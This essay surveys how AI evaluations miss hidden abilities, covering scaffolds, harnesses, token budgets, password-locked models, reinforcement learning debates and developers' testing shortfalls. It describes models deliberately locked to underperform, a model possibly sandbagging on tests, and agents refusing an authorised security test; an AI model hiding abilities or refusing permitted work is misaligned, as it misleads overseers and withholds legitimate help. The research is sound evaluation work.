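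Scaffolds made a larger difference in a computer-security experiment that Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a university's network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's knowledge and under supervision, and ran several AI agents on the same network. One agent was ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising model divides the work among other copies and a separate component checks their findings. Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and seriousness.

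The best of the ten professionals scored 111.4. A version of the ARTEMIS scaffold that combined models from several companies came second with 95.2. A version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2 and beat five of the professionals. GPT-5 scored 38.6 in Codex, ahead of two professionals, and 19.4 in an older scaffold called CyAgent, behind all ten. GPT-5 therefore scored 2.7 times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent.

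Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and a security scaffold called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck in the early stages because its sequence of steps was too rigid. Yet Lin and colleagues saw no refusals in ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models as the two agents that refused. The two refusals are spurious failures because they don't show whether the models could find weaknesses. A safety report that listed them as zeros without giving the reason would mislead its readers.

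ARTEMIS also kept working for longer. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers counted only the first ten to match the human participants. It worked in sessions, summarising its progress at the end of each and then starting again with its memory cleared. On Cybench, a set of short security exercises where endurance matters less, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They write that ARTEMIS improves a model's planning and execution but doesn't add to its knowledge of security. A tester who used only Cybench would have concluded that the scaffold made no difference.

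The comparison used one network and one run of each version of ARTEMIS, and ARTEMIS's developers also designed the scoring. ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals. Only 55% of the GPT-5 version's findings were valid, while eight of the ten professionals had no invalid findings.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes compared with human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

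In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The headline scores come from runs with different reasoning-effort settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, so changing the harness added about 36 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

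OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which investigates the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see what it had done but not why, and had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

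OpenAI's explanation for its own low score deserves some suspicion, because the company has an interest in it and anyone can practise on the public games. However, ARC Prize's later results for Astra, on games that are not public, support the explanation. OpenAI also trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so they would be expected to do badly without it. On this test, the elicitation gap came from the outside tester's set-up, which was worse than the one paying customers already had.

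ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common basis for comparing companies' models, and says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in it. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter better shows what an AI system can do. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although the two figures came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

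Tools can also change the result. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built route planners and other small programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human players had no such help.

### Larger token budgets

An agent may fail because it has run out of tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular. Agents could use up to 50 million tokens on each of AISI's private computer-security tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, they succeeded only with a budget of more than 10 million. Runs at the full limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an ordinary user could easily afford them.

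AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would require 100 million tokens, and the 5 after that 200 million. Testing for further gains soon becomes expensive, especially with many tasks and several attempts at each.

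Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for someone who wants value for money, but an evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do would need a larger one.

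Small token budgets also shorten measured time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of security task that models complete 80% of the time. For the most capable recent models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens needed grows roughly in line with the time a task takes a skilled person, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

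Results outside computer security are much more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on some well-known tests with far larger budgets than testers normally allow. The table shows the average gains across the six models.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
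|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computing tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in programming are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's summary of the research gives a much larger improvement for software engineering, about 25%, but measures it from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. In medicine, however, the usual budget is tiny, and using more than 600 times as many tokens still made almost no difference.

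The two large averages are uncertain because results varied widely between models and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The models could also submit up to 999 answers, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. That is closer to pass@k, the chance of at least one success in several attempts, than to the reliability of a single answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told after each answer whether it was correct, and 8.3 when they weren't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. The higher figures apply only where the user can check each answer, which a patient asking for medical advice usually can't do.

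Extra tokens are sometimes wasted. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. Simulations of different limits suggested that going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens would still bring almost no benefit. The agent was spending its budget without getting closer to a solution. Hitting the limit is therefore a reason to test a larger budget, but it doesn't prove that a larger budget would help.

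*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested how well agents could improve other AI models through post-training. On a test of school mathematics, the agents made about 90% of their improvement in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On a much harder mathematics competition, 14 million extra tokens led to just one more solved problem, which could have been luck. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, when they needed a different one.

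Starting again may be a better use of tokens than extending one long session. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all of them kept improving. It rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, provided that someone can pick out the best attempt, because a person with ten times as many attempts as another will have the best one ten times out of eleven. A single long session gained more at first, but its advantage declined as the budget grew, and beyond a certain point several shorter sessions did better. A tester who gives one agent a very large budget may therefore miss what ten separate attempts would have found with the same total number of tokens.

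### Is the gap growing?

AISI thinks tests with a small, fixed budget can miss more of what models can do as newer models are released, because newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did in its security tests. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. However, AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

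Others doubt that much is left to find. The LessWrong commenter who guessed that the gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 argued that reinforcement learning already draws out most of the easy gains. Two results in programming fit this view. In METR's comparison of coding agents, simple scaffolds did as well as the developers' own products, and on SWE-Bench Pro, doubling an already large budget added a fraction of a point. Tests probably already show a good deal of the models' available programming ability.

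These findings are compatible, because AISI is mostly describing tests with small budgets. An elicitation gap depends on the test as well as the model. The gap widens if models improve while testers keep the limit at 2.5 million tokens, but much of it closes if testers raise the limit to 50 million, even with the same models. The evidence that the gap is growing is strong for long security tasks with fixed limits and weak for programming tests with generous ones.

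The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show whether the gap has grown, either. The better harness added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 37 to GPT-6 Astra's, so the gap appears to have grown in points. But it shrank as a ratio, since Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6. The results also come from different games, the public ones for Sol and the others for Astra, and Astra couldn't have gained any more because it had reached the top of the scale.

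They do, however, suggest a limit to the argument from reinforcement learning. Training in one set-up may draw out an ability there without making it available everywhere. OpenAI's models learn to rely on their earlier reasoning, so they perform much worse in a harness that deletes it. Training that closes the gap in a developer's own products could therefore create one for outside testers who use a generic scaffold. It is unclear how often this happens, since METR's generic scaffolds did not measurably reduce the performance of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

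Both sides know least about messy work, where an agent has no automatic way to check its progress. AISI says that extra computing helps most when an agent can test its own work, and the flat results on HealthBench are consistent with that. Even in programming, code that passes its tests may not be useful. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected many of the contributions that passed the automatic tests. A better scaffold might get the same models to write code that the maintainers would accept, or the models might not yet be able to, and test scores alone can't show which is true.

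## How can a tester tell a hidden ability from a missing one?

The best evidence is how much help a model needs before it succeeds. If a model that consistently failed starts to succeed consistently after a better prompt or a handful of examples, it very probably had the ability already. A model that needs many thousands of examples probably learned the ability from that training. Many cases fall in between, including some that researchers argue about most, such as whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities.

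### When does a model have an ability?

Philosophers have long suggested that a person who would succeed at something if she tried is able to do it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to AI. On their account, a model has an ability if, under at least one set of conditions (including the prompt and text-generation settings), it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

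A tester can judge whether a model attempted a task without assuming that it has intentions. An output counts as an attempt if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose someone tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it would still be 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so the model wasn't adding. The same test can expose memorisation, because a model that has only memorised the answers will fail on new questions of the same kind.

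Harding and Sharadin would exclude outputs that aren't attempts when calculating a success rate. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets the other ten right, it scores 10% when refusals count as failures and 100% when they are excluded. The two agents that refused the security work in the ARTEMIS experiment would have no score rather than a score of zero. But excluding refusals leaves less evidence. Ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, and the model may have answered only the easy questions.

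Harding and Sharadin's account also separates two ways in which a prompt can help. Solved examples mainly show the model which task to attempt, while step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces the number of attempts, which is why an unusual prompt can often draw the ability out. They admit an awkward case, in which this training works so well that no prompt could ever get the model to write hate speech. Most people would then say the model had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed "if it tried".

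*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to show it, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability. For example, asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary in the prompt isn't, because the dictionary already contains the translations.

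Even reasonable prompts can produce very different results. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could detect tampering with its own internal activity. They planted a concept, such as "death" or "programming", while the model processed the first part of a conversation. Then they removed it and asked the model whether a concept had been planted. The chance of a "yes" was 0.3% when they had planted one and 0.2% when they hadn't. After they added a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the chances rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

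Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also examined the model's intermediate calculations and found a strong signal that faded in the last few layers before the output. Researchers with access to a model's internals can therefore sometimes find signs of an ability that doesn't appear in its answers.

It is less certain that the ability is introspection. Planting a concept also changed the model's answers to some unrelated but confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty. However, the model could often pick out the planted concept from among nine, and uncertainty alone wouldn't explain that.

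The same document had the opposite effect on a larger Llama model, reducing its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore heavily favour one of them. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the best conditions for each model separately and comparing the results.

### How little training is enough?

Fine-tuning makes the question harder. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines an ability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity to push its output in some direction. This definition is clear, but it would classify an ability as absent even if ten examples and a few minutes of fine-tuning could produce it. Anyone assessing the danger of a model with public weights would want to know about that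 ability.

Not all fine-tuning counts as eliciting a hidden ability, because enough training could teach a model almost anything. Harding and Sharadin accept that fine-tuning and ordinary training differ only in degree, and they treat a fine-tuned model as a new model. But they think fine-tuning can provide indirect evidence about the original model. If it produces an ability using a tiny fraction of the original training compute, the original model probably already had that ability.

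Researchers have since tried to measure how little training is enough to bring out a hidden ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that trained only a few of a model's parameters, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands closed 95%.

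These numbers are small. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in 700,000. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 bytes, or roughly two lines of text. That is far too little to hold a course in mathematics, so the changes must mostly have given access to abilities stored elsewhere in the model. The 95% result is less clear. 10,000 parameters can store 20,000 bytes, as much as a short instruction manual, so some of the later improvement could be new learning.

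Another approach measures the information that a model absorbs from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the model's surprise at each correct answer, measured in bits. If the model gave the correct answer a probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at 100%. They record the surprise at each example just before the model trains on it, subtract the average surprise of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

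EDL = Σ (surprise at example *i* when first seen − average surprise after training)

The total is called the excess description length (EDL). As an example, three imaginary models are each fine-tuned on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. At first, all three guess, so their surprise is 1 bit per question.

- The first model needs one example to see what the questions are about and then gets everything right. Its EDL is 1 bit.
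- The second improves steadily, and its surprise falls from 1 bit to 0 over the 1,000 examples. Its EDL is about 500 bits.
- The third has training examples with random answers, so it learns nothing that helps with new questions. Its surprise stays at 1 bit throughout, and its EDL is 0.

Before the fine-tuning, all three models would have scored 50%, so the scores couldn't have shown which one had the ability. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast in real models, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. Compute-equivalent gain measures how much an enhancement helps, but not where the improvement came from.

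A low EDL doesn't prove that a model had a hidden ability, however. A model can learn a four-digit door code, which contains only about 13 bits, from one example, even though it didn't know the code before. A low EDL is stronger evidence for a skill like long multiplication, which is too complicated to teach in a few bits. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may improve early in training just by learning the format of the answers. If it starts writing "B" where it used to write a paragraph, its score may jump even though its knowledge of the subject hasn't changed.

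### Tests on models with a known hidden ability

Testers don't know the true limit of an ordinary model's ability, so they can't tell whether an elicitation method has reached it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

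The experiments covered programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters. On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of working.

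Fine-tuning often unlocked abilities that the examples didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance across the subject. Programming examples could also help restore mathematical ability, and vice versa, even when the subjects had different passwords. A tester may therefore not need an example of every dangerous task to find out whether a model can do it.

Poor examples were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from a weaker one, it outperformed the weaker model but often remained well below its true ability, however many examples it had. They point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Such a test could have underestimated the newer model. For the same reason, human examples may not reveal what a model can do on tasks where it is better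 than people.

A tester who has no good examples but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues generated 640 answers in each round, kept the best 64 for fine-tuning, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and finding mistakes, but did much worse in mathematics when the locked model's visible ability was very low. The method can strengthen a correct answer only after one has appeared. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 640 attempts have only about a 6% chance of including a success.

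Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared more methods, again on password-locked models, some of which they had made harder to unlock. They tested the models on programming problems and on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting methods such as giving solved examples or supplying the first words of the answer recovered the ability in both kinds of model. Steering failed. Combining techniques generally helped.

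Programming ability was much harder to recover. With the more firmly locked models, only fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse brought it back. This may be partly because a prompt only has to get the model to pick one letter out of four on a multiple-choice question, while a working program needs many correct choices in a row. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester has access to it.

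Abilities that nobody has deliberately hidden may be harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do the tasks well and then locked them, so the good answers may have remained unusually easy to reach. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking still worked but took two to four times as many examples. If a few good examples fail to unlock an ability, that is real evidence that the ability is missing, but the evidence is weaker if nobody could write good examples.

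### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Today's reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model mostly learns to produce reliably what the base model (the model before this training) already produced sometimes.

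Their main evidence is pass@k for different numbers of attempts, *k*. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises the result by saying that, in many cases, RLVR raised pass@k only when *k* was small. With many attempts, the base model often did better.

Training can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt, while the trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about five and the trained model solves 60. With 100 attempts at each, the base model solves about 99, while the trained model still solves 60.

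Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already generate the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, added new patterns of reasoning. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RLVR methods of early 2025, so longer or better training might do more.

With enough attempts, almost anything can look like an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing any given proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this with two thresholds. A problem is out of reach if the model's chance of solving it is practically zero, and the model can do it if the chance is above some reasonable level. A model has gained an ability when a problem moves from the first group to the second, even if the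 base model could in theory have produced the same solution.

The paper argues that RLVR builds new abilities of this kind by combining old ones. This is plausible because gains on each step multiply, as in Branwen's model of written-out arithmetic. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will succeed more than a third of the time without having learned any new step. Experiments from 2025, which *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* also summarises, suggest that models learn to combine skills in this way, but it remains unclear whether they can learn completely new ones.

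Looking inside the models hasn't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a meaning. Many features involved in reasoning were present from the start and grew stronger, but 13 had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found nearly the opposite: RLVR changed which outputs a model favoured but didn't reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both results could be correct, because training can change one part of a model while leaving another alone, and 13 features are too few to account for much by themselves.

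A base model may also have seen some of the test questions during its original training. If so, its rare successes may come from memory, and reinforcement learning may only be making it recall the answers more often. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes such contamination as one of the main obstacles to resolving the debate. New problems would help, but they soon appear online and end up in the training data of the next models.

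For a tester, how hard it is to find a correct answer matters more than whether the ability is "new". If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a program can check the answers, someone with a modest budget can have the solution today. If an expert has to read every answer instead, the ability is hardly available until training makes it more reliable. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns rare successes into common ones, but much weaker evidence that it creates abilities with no trace in the base model.

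### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study that many people took as proof that reasoning models can't really reason. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of puzzle that the researchers could make harder by degrees. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.

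The models had to write out every move and could not run code. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. The Apple team concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills.

Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. The solutions to some of the larger puzzles were too long to write out within the limit of about 64,000 tokens. The Apple team also gave models a zero for not solving river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, even though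 these puzzles have no solution.

The token limit explains only some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the full solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while the solution for 13 needs about 82,000 and doesn't. Scores for 13 or more disks under those rules therefore can't show whether a model is able to solve the puzzle. But the models were already failing at ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens.

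Small errors could account for much of this. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will produce a perfect list of 1,023 moves only about 36% of the time, and at 99% it will almost never do so. If only perfect lists count, a model that makes one slip gets the same score as a model that can't do the task at all.

Tools change the result almost completely. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, instead of the moves themselves, they could handle 15 disks. Ana's and Ben's tests differ in the same way. Lawsen's result shows that the models could state a correct method, but not necessarily that they could work one out, because many programming textbooks contain solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. To check this with Harding and Sharadin's test, a tester could change the rules or start with the disks in an unusual arrangement, and see whether the models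 changed the program correctly.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (July 2025), repeated two of the puzzles with better methods. Once the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

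So Apple's finding was partly right. Without tools, the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, even ones they could describe correctly. Their performance was also uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in a small, solvable river-crossing puzzle. The claim that the models had hit a general limit on reasoning does not hold, since some of the evidence for it came from impossible puzzles and from the ban on code. The exact puzzle sizes at which these models failed are also a poor guide to what their successors can do.

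### What people can get, and what a model might do

Even a thorough search for hidden abilities may answer only one of two questions about risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes human-bounding elicitation, which estimates the most people could get out of a model, from generalization-bounding elicitation, which estimates how dangerously the model might perform on new inputs. Both use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, but they need different evidence.

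A developer can set an upper limit on what people could get from a model by hiring a red team, a group that plays the attackers, and asking whether the team is at least as capable as the real ones. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably have more skill and time than all the lone terrorists likely to try. If someone later publishes a better scaffold, both sides can use it, so the developer can repeat the test. This stops working when a developer releases the model's weights, because no red team can match every researcher in the world, and the developer can't take the model back if one of them finds something alarming.

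A red team's skill is less relevant when an ability might surface without anyone trying to draw it out. An ordinary user could paste in an article that works like the document in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment. The model itself might also underperform on a test. The developer has to argue that its elicitation covered whatever might unlock the ability later, including inputs that no tester thought to write.

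Fine-tuning a model on human examples may not be enough to reveal a hidden ability. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to work like the experts might do worse than one using its own methods, and the developer would then underestimate what the model can do.

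## Why do capabilities go untested before release?

Even an honest developer would release models with untested abilities, because the number of possible tests grows much faster than any budget, long runs can take days, and outside testers may have only a week or two with a model that is still changing. Some omissions are harder to excuse, such as when Anthropic left standard techniques out of its testing in 2024, though they would have taken little effort.

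### How the tests multiply

Suppose a developer wants to test a model with 10 tools, 5 scaffolds and 4 token budgets in 50 domains, such as organic chemistry or tax law. If it tries the tools one at a time, the number of combinations is

10 × 5 × 4 × 50 = 10,000

Many tasks need two tools at once, such as a browser and a code interpreter. Ten tools make 45 pairs, which add 45,000 combinations to test. If the model can have any selection of the tools, including none, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections and just over a million combinations.

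Each combination also needs more than one run. With 20 tasks per domain and five attempts at each task, the original 10,000 combinations would require a million runs. If every run cost $10, the average for the 50-million-token runs in AISI's security tests, the total would be $10 million. If each run took two hours and the developer could do 1,000 at once, testing would take 83 days. For a large AI company, the time would probably be a bigger obstacle than the money.

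Testing every combination would be impractical, so a developer could give the model all ten tools at once, use only the largest token budget and keep the two best scaffolds, which leaves 100 combinations. These shortcuts assume that extra tools do no harm and that a scaffold that works well on one kind of task will also suit others. These assumptions often hold, but in the ARTEMIS experiment the choice of scaffold made little difference on short exercises and a large difference on a real network.

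The calculation also leaves out the wording of the prompt, which was all that AI Dungeon players changed when they got GPT-3 to do arithmetic, and any domains that nobody at the developer has thought of. The developer's choice of tests depends partly on what it expects and wants to find, but even a neutral choice would leave most of the combinations untested.

### Deadlines and long runs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities. The first version called for a round of tests every three months. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round three days late. Anthropic says its teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation, which made the tests better. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

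More time between rounds of testing allows more careful tests, but it also means relying on older results. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off in July 2026, when it changed the rules for its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. A report can now describe the risks as of a chosen date before publication, so that staff don't have to rush their analysis of very recent changes. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered events up to 15 July, 30 days earlier.

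Long runs make it harder to correct mistakes before a deadline. A tester can fix a bad prompt and rerun a ten-minute test dozens of times in a day, but a 20-hour test allows only about one try a day, or 14 in two weeks. More computers allow more runs at once, but they don't make each run finish sooner. A tester who finds a scaffold bug on the fifth day of a week-long run has lost five days. Repeating a large test can also be expensive, as ARC Prize's bills for GPT-6 Astra showed.

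### What Anthropic left out in 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic published a new version of its policy and listed ways it had fallen short of the old one. Some of its evaluations had not used basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting, which the AI Dungeon players had used four years earlier.

Anthropic played down the omission. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that these techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance", and Anthropic wrote in the longer list of shortfalls that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected the second statement in an online discussion, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that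 better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

The employee made a better defence by admitting that the scores were too low and arguing only that the decision was still safe. An underestimate doesn't make the decision unsafe if the model's true capabilities are still below the threshold. To use this argument, a developer needs to know how far the model is from the threshold and how much the missing techniques could add. Anthropic said in its announcement that the models were "sufficiently far from the thresholds", but it didn't give a figure for the distance or the possible gain. The company recorded the limitations of its tests in an internal report, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust.

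The missing techniques could have made a large difference. Anthropic's old policy called for a sixfold buffer, a safety margin meant to allow for further scaling of its models. On some tests, Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain of each technique above six, enough to use up the whole buffer. Anthropic also admits, though not in the announcement, that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer. It couldn't confidently predict the margin with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

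However, those estimates come from older models, and leaving out the techniques would probably have made less difference by 2024. The employee also explained that Anthropic uses a warning score, which staff call the "yellow line". Once a model passes it, they can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, but the model may still be some way from having it. This gave the company a second margin for error.

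The defence was probably sound for the models of 2024, but it works only while models are far below the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. For a model that close to the threshold, significant under-elicitation could change the decision.

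Lack of money or time doesn't explain the omission well. Asking a model to show its reasoning takes one extra sentence in the prompt and makes the answers longer. Best-of-N with ten answers costs about ten times as much per task, which a company that trains such models can afford. Anthropic doesn't explain why its teams left these techniques out, but it says it now tracks such gaps systematically, which suggests it hadn't done so before. Other developers may have had the same gaps without looking for or reporting them.

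### METR's two weeks with o1-preview

Outside testers usually have less time than the developer and know less about the model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, METR, an outside tester, got access to an early version on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. Testing ended on 9 September, so METR had only six days with o1-preview. METR's list of its work, *Evaluation reports*, dates the resulting report 12 September.

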